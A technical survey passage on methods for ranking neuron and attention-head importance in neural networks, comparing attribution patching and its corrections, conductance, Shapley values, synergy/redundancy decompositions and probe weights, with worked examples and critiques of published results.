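In an early test of accuracy, Syed and colleagues applied attribution patching to edges, the connections between components, in a small transformer that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained little of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that the method overestimates effects by about a factor of two. But a correlation this weak would produce a slope of about 0.52 even if the estimated and exact effects had the same spread, so the slope is weak evidence of a general bias.

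They have better evidence for the largest outliers. When they moved one edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so a line that continues the initial slope overshoots. Despite these errors, attribution patching was better overall than a search that used exact patches at recovering the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand.

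The effects of single neurons are much easier to estimate. In the 2026 measurements on Gemma, the absolute errors of attribution patching totaled 1.4% to 1.8% of the summed absolute effects, depending on the task. One neuron changes the running vector only slightly, and a straight line is usually a good approximation over such a small change. The figures come from three layers and three simple language tasks. A sum over 14,336 neurons can also hide large errors on a few of them.

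### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients avoid relying on the slope at a single point. The method chooses a baseline input x′, such as a black image, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, and averages the gradient along the way. The score of input feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended this to hidden neurons and named the result conductance. As the input moves along the path, each neuron's activation changes. A neuron's conductance is the sum, over the whole path, of the output's gradient with respect to that activation times the change in the activation. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output and its baseline value.

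Conductance with S steps along the path takes S forward and backward passes per input, and the same passes can score every neuron. Dhamdhere and colleagues used a slower implementation, and they limited their ablation test to 100 images because that implementation did not scale well.

In that test, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several scores with the damage from ablating single filters in an image classifier. The correlation with the damage was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for activation times gradient. They argue that the test favours the gradient score, because removing one filter at a time is close to computing a gradient. They are right, so conductance is the worse choice for predicting single ablations. Conductance did better when they used the scores to select filters for training a new classifier. With five filters, average accuracy over four sets of image classes was 69% for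 conductance and 57% for activation times gradient. With 20 filters, the gap shrank to about 3 points.

A path can also vary one neuron's activation while the others in its layer stay fixed. The average gradient along this path, multiplied by r − a, is exactly F(r) − F(a), so with enough steps the method reproduces single ablation. But it needs S forward and backward passes for each neuron, while ablating the neuron directly gives the exact difference in one forward pass.

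### Flat gradients when neurons overlap

Overlapping neurons can saturate a later layer so that its output no longer responds to either of them. The table compares the scores for two identical neurons that feed a saturating output. Ablation sets activations to zero, and the conductance scores apply when both activations rise together from zero.

| Score of each neuron | min(1, a₁ + a₂), both at 1 (network B) | min(1, a₁ + a₂), both at 0.6 | 1 − e^−(a₁ + a₂), both at 1 |
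|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Same, with the curvature term | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Exact single ablation | 0 | 0.4 | 0.23 |
| Conductance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Damage from removing both | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |

In network B, attribution patching exactly predicts the effect of ablating one neuron, but both methods miss the neurons. Ten copies of the neuron instead of two would also have zero gradient. If the two activations are each 0.6, the gradient is still zero, but removing one neuron lowers the sum from 1.2 to 0.6 and the output from 1 to 0.6. Exact ablation would find both neurons in this case, so the error comes from the gradient approximation.

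The last column has both kinds of error. Attribution patching underestimates the single damage, and even the two exact single damages add up to only 0.47, a little over half of the joint damage.

Conductance gives the correct total in every column because its path passes through the region where the output still responds. But like Zhu and Apley's method, it also gives each neuron 0.5 in network C, so it doesn't distinguish interchangeable neurons from complementary ones.

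### Cancelling paths and the two corrections in AtP*

A neuron can also affect the output through several routes with opposite signs. Suppose it raises a logit by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the later layer's response by 10%, the estimate becomes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. This differs from network D, where two neurons cancel each other and their single scores are both correct.

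Kramár and colleagues identified saturated attention and this kind of cancellation as the main reasons that neurons and other components were wrongly left out of the top of the ranking. They corrected both problems in a variant called AtP*.

An attention head compares a query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens and passes the results through a softmax, which turns them into weights that sum to 1. These weights determine how much the head reads from each token. When nearly all the weight is on one token, small changes to a query or key have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if replacing the query or key would move the weight elsewhere. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly for each replaced query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after the weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. The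 method corrects the scores of queries and keys, but not those of MLP neurons.

GradDrop, the correction for cancellation, does apply to neurons. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the network's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1, because blocking the neuron's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the network in the example has 32 layers and the negative route runs through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other 30 gives 0.01. The score is 1.3/31, or about 0.04, which is about four times the original estimate but still below the true 0.1.

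GradDrop requires L backward passes, or the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 if it reuses intermediate results. For Llama, that is 32 passes without reuse or about 17 with it, both far fewer than 458,752.

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. On a prompt to name a city's country, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three most important neurons that plain attribution patching had missed. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between its effects through later layers.

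With both corrections, AtP* still missed a small minority of the important components in the largest Pythia model. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so it matters less in averages over many prompts. For MLP neurons, Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* on a single pair of prompts and plain attribution patching on a larger set.

### The second-order correction

Another way to improve the estimate is to add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

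F(r) − F(a) ≈ (r − a)F′(a) + ½(r − a)²F″(a).

The second derivative F″ describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of this curvature comes from the later layers rather than the neuron's activation function. The later layers' curvature was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own and almost uncorrelated with it. They therefore compute the second-derivative term through the whole network with a Hessian-vector product, which differentiates the gradient along the direction of the patch. If the patch is too large for one correction, they divide it into K steps and correct each, which reduces the bound on the remaining error in proportion to 1/K².

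Their main tests used attention heads. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name completion | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name completion | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
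| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works well on name completion in GPT-2 and Llama but barely helps on facts, where the corrupted prompt contains a random token. In Pythia-410M, one step overshoots and doubles the error.

A good correction can bring a ranking closer to the exact one. For example, a head in GPT-2 that detects repeated tokens ranks 7th by exact effect. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

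For neurons, the reduction in error depends on where researchers apply the patch. Zhang and Wang reduced the error by 56% to 67% when they patched a neuron before its nonlinearity. They reduced it by only 2% to 7% when they patched after the nonlinearity, where most researchers record a neuron's activation, because the output is already close to linear there.

A more serious objection is that each corrected component needs its own forward pass and two backward passes, while an exact ablation needs one forward pass and leaves no approximation error. Zhang and Wang also propose correcting only components whose curvature term is large relative to the first-order estimate. But computing that ratio already requires the Hessian-vector product, so the selection saves computation only in the multi-step version.

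Timings in the later paper by Zhang, Zheng and Wang support this. On name completion in Gemma-2-9B, the one-step correction of 256 neurons took 18.7 seconds per layer and left an error of 1.32%. Exactly measuring the neurons with the largest estimates took 2.6 seconds and left an error of 1.29%. The four-step correction of 256 neurons took 132 seconds, longer than the 125 seconds it took to measure all 14,336 neurons exactly.

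Hessian-vector products might be more useful for interactions. One product, taken along one neuron's patch, gives a second-order estimate of that neuron's interaction with every other neuron, so N products would cover all N²/2 pairs. In another experiment, on attention heads, Zhang and colleagues found that one product took about as much compute as 15 exact patches. If the same ratio held for Llama's neurons, all the pairs would take about 10 hours per prompt instead of 17 years. The weakness is saturation, as in network B, where the second derivatives and the gradients are both zero.

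### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two forward passes and one backward pass of attribution patching but replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older method distributes an output backwards through a network under rules designed to preserve the total. GELU, a common activation function, multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. An ordinary gradient includes the change in this factor, while RelP holds the factor constant, along with the attention weights and the scaling in normalisation layers.

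The choice of estimation method can greatly affect accuracy for whole layers. On 100 name-completion prompts in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and exact effects of patching MLP outputs was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better across the seven other models that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested, mostly on MLP outputs and the running vector. But an MLP output is the sum of thousands of neurons' contributions, and attribution patching has much less room for improvement on single neurons.

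Because RelP holds the attention weights constant, its score for a neuron leaves out any effect the neuron has by changing which token a later head reads from. AtP* instead recomputes the weights.

A rule of this kind would change the result for network B. When both activations are 1, the output is half their sum, and holding that factor of one half constant gives each neuron a score of 0.5. This divides the credit sensibly, but it differs from the score of zero that single ablation gives.

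### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

A few exact measurements take little compute, so Zhang and colleagues use them to correct the estimates for other neurons. Their method, Guided-AP, runs 256 exact patches per layer. It uses 64 on a representative sample of neurons, takes the median error of attribution patching in that sample, and adds this amount to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. It uses the other 192 on the neurons with the largest estimates.

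On Gemma-2-9B, this left errors of 0.7% to 1.2%, which is 17% to 26% lower in absolute terms than spending the same time only on the largest estimates. Part of this gain came from rounding, and scoring the same estimates against a reference with a more precise final calculation reduced the gain to between 10% and 23%.

The improvement matters less for a ranking than you would expect from these percentages. Adding the same number to every unmeasured neuron's score doesn't change their order by signed score, and both methods already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

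### Errors that exact ablation leaves in place

The joint effect of ablating a group of neurons is the sum of the gradient estimates, the errors in those estimates, and the interaction between the neurons, which ablating one neuron at a time does not measure. In the smooth example in the table of overlapping neurons, the gradient estimates account for 0.27 of the joint damage of 0.86, their errors for 0.19, and the interaction for 0.40. Better approximations can recover the 0.19 but not the 0.40.

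Exact ablation removes the errors caused by the gradient approximation: overshooting on a curve, near-cancellation of opposing routes, and the zero gradient of KL divergence. It also removes the error caused by a flat gradient if ablating one neuron is enough to leave the flat region. But it would still give zero to both neurons in B and count the damage in C twice. It would also miss a neuron if a dormant backup compensates for its loss, and Kramár and colleagues accept that their exact reference has this fault.

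The interaction matters more in some groups than in others. It accounts for almost all of the joint effect of the six "an" neurons, although the use of KL divergence may explain part of that. In Yavuz's experiment, the joint effects were only about a fifth smaller than the sums of the single effects. Zhang and colleagues compared the curvature of each attention head in Qwen3-8B with its second-order interactions with the 1,151 other heads. For the median head, the combined interactions (the square root of their summed squares) were 77 times as large as the head's own curvature, which makes the interaction for a typical pair a little over twice as large. The second-order correction of single effects therefore adds a term smaller than many of those it omits.

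At 200 passes per second, a researcher can run 720,000 passes in an hour. Using them to replace gradient estimates with exact single ablations would remove an error of 1% or 2% if Llama's neurons behave like Gemma's. The researcher could instead use the hour to jointly ablate several hundred thousand pairs or larger groups. For overlapping neurons that is probably the better use, provided the researcher chooses the groups using something other than single effects.

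## Averaging a neuron's contribution over many combinations

Single ablation measures what a neuron adds when every other neuron is present. An experimenter could just as well measure what it adds when half or all of the others are missing. The Shapley value averages the neuron's contribution over all these cases. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members.

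### The Shapley value

Write v(S) for the network's performance when the neurons in the set S work normally and all the others are ablated. If there are n neurons, the Shapley value of neuron i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

summed over every set S that doesn't contain i. The last bracket is what neuron i adds to S. The fraction is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. So we could also calculate the value by starting with every neuron ablated, restoring them one at a time in random order, recording how much performance rises when neuron i comes back, and averaging over all orders.

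The Shapley value is the only score with all four of these properties:

- The values of all the neurons sum to v(all) − v(none), the total that there is to share out.
- Two neurons that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- A neuron that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- If performance is the sum of two measures, a neuron's value is the sum of its values for each.

The proof in *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) shows why no other score meets the requirements. They write v as a weighted sum of simple measures, each of which equals 1 if every neuron in a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. For each measure, neurons outside the group add nothing and get zero, while those inside are interchangeable and must share the 1 equally. Additivity then determines the scores for v.

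With two neurons there are only two orders, so

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(12) − v(2)] = ½G₁ + ½D₁.

A neuron's value is the average of the gain from adding it alone and the damage from removing it alone. In network B, where either neuron is enough, the gain is 1 and the damage is 0. In network C, where the output requires both neurons, the gain is 0 and the damage is 1. All four neurons therefore score one half, although single ablation gives each neuron 0 in B and 1 in C. The dormant backup in network E also scores one half, even though it contributes nothing in normal operation.

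The values at least sum to the intact output of 1 in both B and C, while the single damages sum to 0 in B and 2 in C.

### Copies share the credit

If k neurons are interchangeable, only the first to be restored adds anything. Each comes first in 1/k of the orders, so each gets 1/k of the credit.

Suppose ten identical neurons supply a function worth 50 points of accuracy, and another neuron supplies an unrelated function worth 8 points. Each of the ten gets a value of 5, because the first two properties force an equal split of a fixed total, and the other neuron gets 8. An engineer who deleted the ten lowest-ranked neurons would lose 50 points and keep a neuron worth 8. Better estimates wouldn't help, because these values are exact.

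Ten complementary neurons would also get 5 points each, since only the last one restored adds any points. In this case the ranking is misleading even for a single deletion, because deleting any one of the ten removes all 50 points.

A duplicate can also change the values of neurons that it doesn't duplicate. Suppose a network needs neuron A and at least one of B and C. Without C, A and B get 1/2 each. With C present, A gets 2/3, because it completes the function whenever it isn't the first to be restored. B completes it only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B, so they get 1/6 each. Together B and C get 1/3, less than the 1/2 that B got without C. If any one of the three neurons were enough, adding C would instead raise this share from 1/2 to 2/3.

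Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derive the general version of this result for input features. They take a model with features A, B and C, where C always equals B, and rewrite it using only A and B. The two versions make the same predictions on all real data, but the Shapley values of both A and B differ between them. If B were a sensitive attribute such as race, and C a perfect proxy for it, two audits of effectively the same model could produce different estimates of how much it relied on race.

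This objection is weaker for neurons. An analyst can choose whether to count a proxy as a separate feature, but a spare neuron is part of the network, and A has in fact become harder to replace than B. The objection is stronger when researchers compare two networks that compute the same function with different numbers of copies, or when they score clusters of neurons in one study and single neurons in another.

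Kumar and colleagues discuss a solution proposed by Frye and colleagues, which averages only over orders that put causes before their effects. A feature that only copies its cause then gets no credit. Two copies in the same layer of a network would still split the credit, because neither causes the other. If the values come from ablation, the rule could also have the reverse of its intended effect when one neuron passes on another's signal. The later neuron would get all the credit, because restoring the earlier one first has no effect while the later one is missing.

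### Sampling orders instead of trying them all

Exact Shapley values require the performance of every subset of neurons, which is out of reach for all but small groups. Ghorbani and Zou estimate them for the filters of image networks as follows:

1. Put all the filters in a random order.
2. Starting from the intact network, remove the filters in that order by mean ablation.
3. Credit each filter with the fall in accuracy when it goes.
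4. Repeat with new orders, and average each filter's credits.

They add two shortcuts. One, truncation, stops going through an order once accuracy falls below a threshold and counts the remaining filters' contributions as zero for that order. Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters before its final layer, stops working when about 10% of its filters are missing, so truncation saves more than 90% of the passes.

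The other shortcut comes from multi-armed bandits, the problem of dividing a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value. It samples a filter only while the interval contains the current estimate of the 100th-largest value, because it is unclear only then whether the filter belongs in the top 100. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this method used 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling, and the values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988.

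### Thirty filters in Inception-v3

Ghorbani and Zou estimated the Shapley values of Inception-v3's filters on half of the ImageNet validation images and tested the resulting ranking on the other half. Removing the top 10 filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. Removing the top 30, less than 0.2% of the total, reduced accuracy to chance. When they ranked filters by conductance instead, they had to remove about twice as many for a similar drop in accuracy.

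Ghorbani and Zou also compared the ranking with single ablation, using accuracy on one image class at a time, and found that removing the filters with the highest Shapley values did more damage. This comparison matters most here, but it put single ablation at a disadvantage. They scored each class on 25 images, so accuracy could change only in steps of 4 percentage points. Most single ablations presumably changed nothing, which would have left their filters tied at zero. Averaging over many orders breaks such ties even when no filters interact.

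The results show that the top filters matter together, but we can't tell from them how many important filters the ranking missed, because a group of interchangeable filters with low values would never be tested.

The Inception-v3 run took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each, or about 25,000 core-hours. Ghorbani and Zou report 45 million forward passes, each on 128 images. But they also report 3,000 orders, most with fewer than 1,500 removals, which makes about 4.5 million passes, so one of these figures must be wrong by a factor of ten. Either way, the bandit rule can't have met its stopping condition, because with the paper's settings the filter ranked 100th would need about 70,000 samples before its interval was narrow enough. The removal test is therefore better evidence for the ranking than the confidence intervals.

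Ghorbani and Zou say their method takes about as much computation as conductance, which took 19 hours. But they computed conductance separately for each filter. If all the filters shared the same passes, 50 steps on each of 100 images should need only 5,000 forward and backward passes.

For a language model, running through one complete order takes as many passes as ablating every neuron once. At the speed assumed earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, 1,000 orders would take 27 days per prompt. If truncation saved the same proportion of passes as it did in Inception-v3, they would still take nearly three days.

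### Networks trained with and without regularisation

Dixit and colleagues use Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis, which samples orders in the same way but without the bandit rule. They applied it to digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons, trained with L1 regularisation, L2 regularisation (a penalty on squared weights) or no regularisation. They repeated each version ten times and ablated neurons by setting them to zero.

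In the regularised networks, removing the 40 neurons with the highest values reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without regularisation, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy only to 50%, and removing the other 160 lowered accuracy slightly.

These tests complement each other, because removing one group leaves exactly the other. In the unregularised networks, the top 40 neurons alone nearly matched the full network's accuracy of above 90%, while the other 160 alone achieved 50%. Chance is about 10%, so the groups added roughly 80 and 40 points separately, but only about 80 together. This shortfall indicates that the groups are partly interchangeable, although the ceiling on accuracy may have contributed to it. The regularised networks show no sign of overlap, since the 160 neurons contributed nothing even on their own.

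Dixit and colleagues conclude that unregularised networks spread their computation more widely, which makes them more robust to damage. They measure the spread with an index based on the squared Shapley values. The index is 0 if one neuron has all the credit and 1 if all neurons have equal credit. The evidence for robustness comes from the removal tests, because the index can be the same for networks that differ in robustness. Ten copies of a neuron and ten complementary neurons both score 1, but a network can lose nine of the copies and still work, whereas it can't lose any of the complementary neurons.

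Dixit and colleagues also scored the 256 expert blocks of Mixtral, a 56-billion-parameter language model. Scoring them with 1,000 sampled orders took just under nine days on one A100 GPU. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values for arithmetic lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 14 points, about as much as removing a single top expert. The researchers suggest that redundancy helped the model withstand the loss. If so, some of the 70 may have low values because they share credit with others, but many small, independent contributions could also add up to 14 points. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from individual values whether two neurons overlap.

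### Choosing which neurons to freeze

In continual learning, a network trains on several tasks in turn, and training on a new task often destroys what it learned before. In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) try to prevent this by freezing the most important filters after each task. They rank the filters by Shapley value, which they estimate with Ghorbani and Zou's method. The network can still use the frozen filters on later tasks, but training no longer changes their weights.

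They report 41.30% accuracy on ImageNet after ten tasks, compared with 38.42% for the best competing method that also stores no old training examples. But their table comparing computation lists their own method at 39.42% in the same setting, which would reduce its lead from 2.9 points to 1. Their method needed about 1.24 times as much computation as the competing one. They also tried to compute exact values on a small dataset, but the run was 30% complete after a week on four GPUs.

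Their method outperformed Winning SubNetworks, which also freezes part of the network, by a much larger margin. On CIFAR-100, their method scored 79.8% and Winning SubNetworks scored 64.0% when the network was given the task each image came from. Vahedifar and colleagues credit the Shapley ranking for this gap, but Winning SubNetworks also differs in that it selects individual weights rather than whole filters.

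Dilution could do harm in this application. If ten filters share an essential function, freezing any one of them would preserve it, but all ten may fall below the cut-off, and training on the next task could then overwrite them all.

### Combinations the network never meets

A neuron is equally likely to come at any position in a random order, so in half of the orders at least half of the other neurons are missing when the experimenter measures the neuron's contribution. Most of the resulting network states never occur on any input. Replacing thousands of activations together causes a far worse extrapolation problem than replacing one.

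Kumar and colleagues raise the same objection about input features. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial combinations that one popular Shapley method generates. The method's explanations made these models look fair. Conditional replacement would avoid such combinations, but here it requires a model of the data for every subset.

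Truncation avoids the strangest states by leaving out the network's behaviour after it has broken down. In Inception-v3, this restricts the average to cases where at least about 90% of the filters are present. But the result that two interchangeable neurons get one half each depends on the rest of the network still working when most of it is missing.

Suppose a network works normally until a tenth of its filters have been removed, then fails completely. A filter with no copy gets credit if it is among the first tenth removed, which happens 10% of the time. One of two interchangeable filters gets credit only if it is among the first tenth and its copy was removed before it, which happens 0.5% of the time. If the pair's function is as valuable as that of the filter without a copy, each of the pair gets a twentieth of that filter's credit, rather than half.

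In a fragile network, the Shapley value is therefore close to the average effect of ablating the neuron when a few other random neurons are also removed. It misses interchangeable neurons almost as badly as single ablation does, and it requires much more computation.

Training with dropout can make a network less fragile. Dropout switches off random filters during training, so the network is regularly trained with some filters missing. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet this way. Its Shapley values were closer to zero than the first network's, and its performance fell less when top filters were removed, though removing the top 30 still destroyed it. They suggest that dropout encourages redundancy.

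Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, reject the objection about unnatural states. They define importance as what the deployed model does under a stated intervention, so they want to measure its behaviour in unusual states and don't treat it as an error. Like single ablation, this definition is more useful to someone who plans to remove components than to someone who wants to explain how the network processes ordinary inputs.

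### Uniqueness, redundancy and synergy

Since a Shapley value of one half can mean either that a neuron is dispensable or that it is essential, Aghilar and colleagues replace the average with three numbers. Their method, Stochastic Hi-Fi, starts from the same measurements. For each set C of other components, which they call a context, the gain from component i is the fall in loss when i joins C. They then take the smallest gain over all contexts, the largest gain, and the stand-alone gain, where C is empty:

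- uniqueness U = smallest gain
- redundancy R = stand-alone gain − smallest gain
- synergy S = largest gain − stand-alone gain

These three quantities add up to the largest gain. Redundancy is positive if the component adds less to some combination of other components than it does alone, and synergy is positive if it adds more to some combination than it does alone. The table applies these definitions to the earlier examples, treating a rise in output as a fall in loss.

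| Component | Single ablation | Shapley value | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either neuron in A (additive) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either neuron in B (interchangeable) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either neuron in C (complementary) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One of ten interchangeable neurons | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One of ten complementary neurons | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One input of a three-way XOR | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

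The three numbers separate B from C, and because they depend on the extreme gains rather than the average, copies don't dilute them. The numbers don't show how many copies a neuron has or which neurons are its copies.

With only two neurons, R and S give the same information as the sign of the interaction. Aghilar and colleagues use the three-way XOR in the last row to argue that signed pair scores aren't enough. Its output is 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are on, and each input is on half the time. To remove an input, they replace it with a random value. If any input is missing, the model's output is wrong half the time, so the expected squared error is 1/2. With all three inputs, the error is 0. Adding an input therefore reduces the expected error only if the other two are already present, and then by 1/2, so U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2.

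The Shapley interaction index, a common pair score, averages the interaction between two components over all contexts. For two inputs of a three-input XOR, the only other component is the third input. When that input is unknown, the expected output is 1/2 whatever we know about the pair, so the interaction is 0. When it is known, learning both members of the pair moves the expected output from 1/2 to the correct answer (0 or 1), so the interaction is −1/2 or +1/2. The average is therefore −1/4 or +1/4. So the same two inputs appear complementary when the answer is 1 and interchangeable when it is 0. Other pair scores, such as the Shapley–Taylor index, give zero for every pair because they assign three-way effects to a separate three-way term.

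Part of this failure comes from the choice of measure. Aghilar and colleagues calculate U, R and S from the loss, but the pair scores in their proof use the model's output. If we instead calculate the Shapley interaction index from the fall in loss, it is +1/4 for every input, which correctly indicates synergy. The theorem still shows that a researcher who looks only at pairs can miss a three-way effect. It is weaker evidence against signed interaction scores in general, and Aghilar and colleagues describe it as an exact failure in one minimal case.

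### Ten attention heads in GPT-2

Aghilar and colleagues tested the decomposition on ten attention heads of GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task. Ten heads have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, so the researchers could measure every one. They used mean ablation and measured the logit difference between the two names on 30 prompts. Repeating this with five sets of prompts took about 21 minutes on one CPU. The table gives the results for five of the heads, labelled by layer and position.

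| Head | Role in the task | U | R | S | Stand-alone gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Copies the right name | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 | 0.153 | 0.191 |
| 9.9 | Copies the right name | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 | −0.052 | 0.534 |
| 10.0 | Copies the right name | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 | −0.235 | 0.783 |
| 8.6 | Suppresses the repeated name | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 | 0.467 | 1.815 |
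| 5.5 | Detects the repetition | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 | 0.369 | 1.508 |

Aghilar and colleagues emphasise heads such as 9.9 and 10.0, which have high synergy but a stand-alone gain near or below zero. They describe these heads as nearly invisible to ordinary activation patching. But the stand-alone gain is what a head adds when the other nine are ablated, whereas single ablation removes only the head being tested. A head that copies a name depends on earlier heads to pick the right name, so it unsurprisingly does little without them, but single ablation might well detect it.

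A high redundancy R doesn't always mean that other heads can replace a component. Head 9.6 has an R of 1.368, although it never improves the logit difference by more than 0.191. Nearly all of its redundancy comes from a context in which it lowers the logit difference by 1.214. If other heads could replace it, its gain would fall to zero when they were present, not below zero.

Aghilar and colleagues define the synergy of a pair of heads as its largest positive interaction in any context, and its redundancy as its largest negative interaction. Some of the results fit the heads' known functions. Two heads that detect the repeated name by different methods had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. Pairs in which a suppressing head uses a detecting head's signal had an average synergy of 0.383 and a redundancy of 0.003.

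Aghilar and colleagues' figures show more synergy than redundancy between heads with the same role. Average synergy and redundancy are 0.272 and 0.165 for pairs of name-copying heads, and 0.200 and 0.039 for pairs of suppressing heads. Aghilar and colleagues predicted that these pairs would be mainly redundant and write that the prediction held, but their figures contradict this.

They then extended the analysis to 26 heads. These have 67 million subsets, and testing them all at the same speed would take about six months for one set of prompts. The larger analysis includes every context from the smaller one, since the extra 16 heads can all be left in place. The smallest gain therefore cannot rise, and the largest interactions cannot fall. Yet the uniqueness of head 9.6 rose from −1.214 to −1.061, and the average synergy between suppressing heads fell from 0.200 to 0.148. Unless the prompts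 differed, the larger analysis must have missed some of the extreme contexts. Aghilar and colleagues warn that missing such contexts leads to overestimates of uniqueness. An average over sampled contexts doesn't have this bias, so the Shapley value is easier to estimate for large groups, even though it gives less information about each neuron.

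## Ranking neurons by probe weights and correlations

Ranking neurons by the size of their weights in a linear probe needs no ablation. A single training run fits all the weights together, so a neuron's score depends on which other neurons the probe can use instead.

### How the weights become a ranking

Suppose the probe has to predict whether a word is a noun. If the neurons' activations on the word are a₁ to aₙ, a logistic probe estimates the probability as

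P(noun) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + θ₁a₁ + … + θₙaₙ.

Training chooses the constant b and the weights θ that minimise the prediction loss plus a penalty:

−Σ ln P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|θᵢ| + λ₂ Σθᵢ².

The first sum runs over the labelled words and the other two over the neurons. An L1 probe (the lasso) uses only the λ₁ term, an L2 probe (ridge) uses only the λ₂ term, and the elastic net uses both. A penalty is usually necessary because there are often more neurons than labelled examples, in which case many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly.

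The score is the absolute weight |θᵢ|. It depends on the scale of the neuron's activations, since a neuron whose activations are ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect. The comparisons below assume all activations are on a common scale.

### Identical neurons under three penalties

If two neurons always have the same activation, the data determine only the sum of their weights, θ₁ + θ₂, and the split between them depends on the penalty. The table gives the penalties for a sum of 2, with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1.

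| Weights of the two copies | L1 | L2 | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 and −1 | 4 | 10 | 14 |

The L1 penalty is the same for every split in which the weights have the same sign. The L2 penalty equals ½(θ₁ + θ₂)² + ½(θ₁ − θ₂)². The first term is the same for every split, so the penalty is smallest when the weights are equal. The elastic net penalty is also smallest at equal weights because it includes an L2 term.

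An L1 penalty doesn't determine how weight is split between two identical neurons, so the split depends on the software. A solver that starts from zero and optimises one weight at a time puts all the weight on the copy it reaches first, because using the second copy as well wouldn't improve the result. Real neurons are rarely exact copies, so there is usually one best L1 solution. But if two neurons are nearly identical, changing a few training examples can be enough to move the weight from one to the other.

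Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proposed the combined penalty partly for this reason. Under this penalty, strongly correlated predictors tend to enter or leave the model together, which they call a grouping effect, while the L1 term still removes weak predictors.

A ranking can keep identical neurons together and still rank them incorrectly. Suppose the quantity to predict is the sum of a strong signal, 0.4 times a second signal and 0.04 times a third, where the signals are independent and each has a variance of 1. Three identical neurons carry the strong signal, and one neuron carries each of the others. The table shows the weights for a linear probe that minimises mean squared error, with each penalty set to 0.1.

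| Neuron | L1 | L2 | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy of the strong signal | Any same-sign split of 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Neuron with the second signal | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Neuron with the third signal | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

Under L2, each of k copies gets a weight of 1/(k + λ₂), while the neuron with the second signal gets 0.4/(1 + λ₂). With three copies, each ranks below the second neuron, whose signal is less than half as strong. With ten, each copy's weight is 0.10. A stronger penalty raises the number of copies needed to reverse the ranking, to five at λ₂ = 1. Shapley values also dilute credit across copies.

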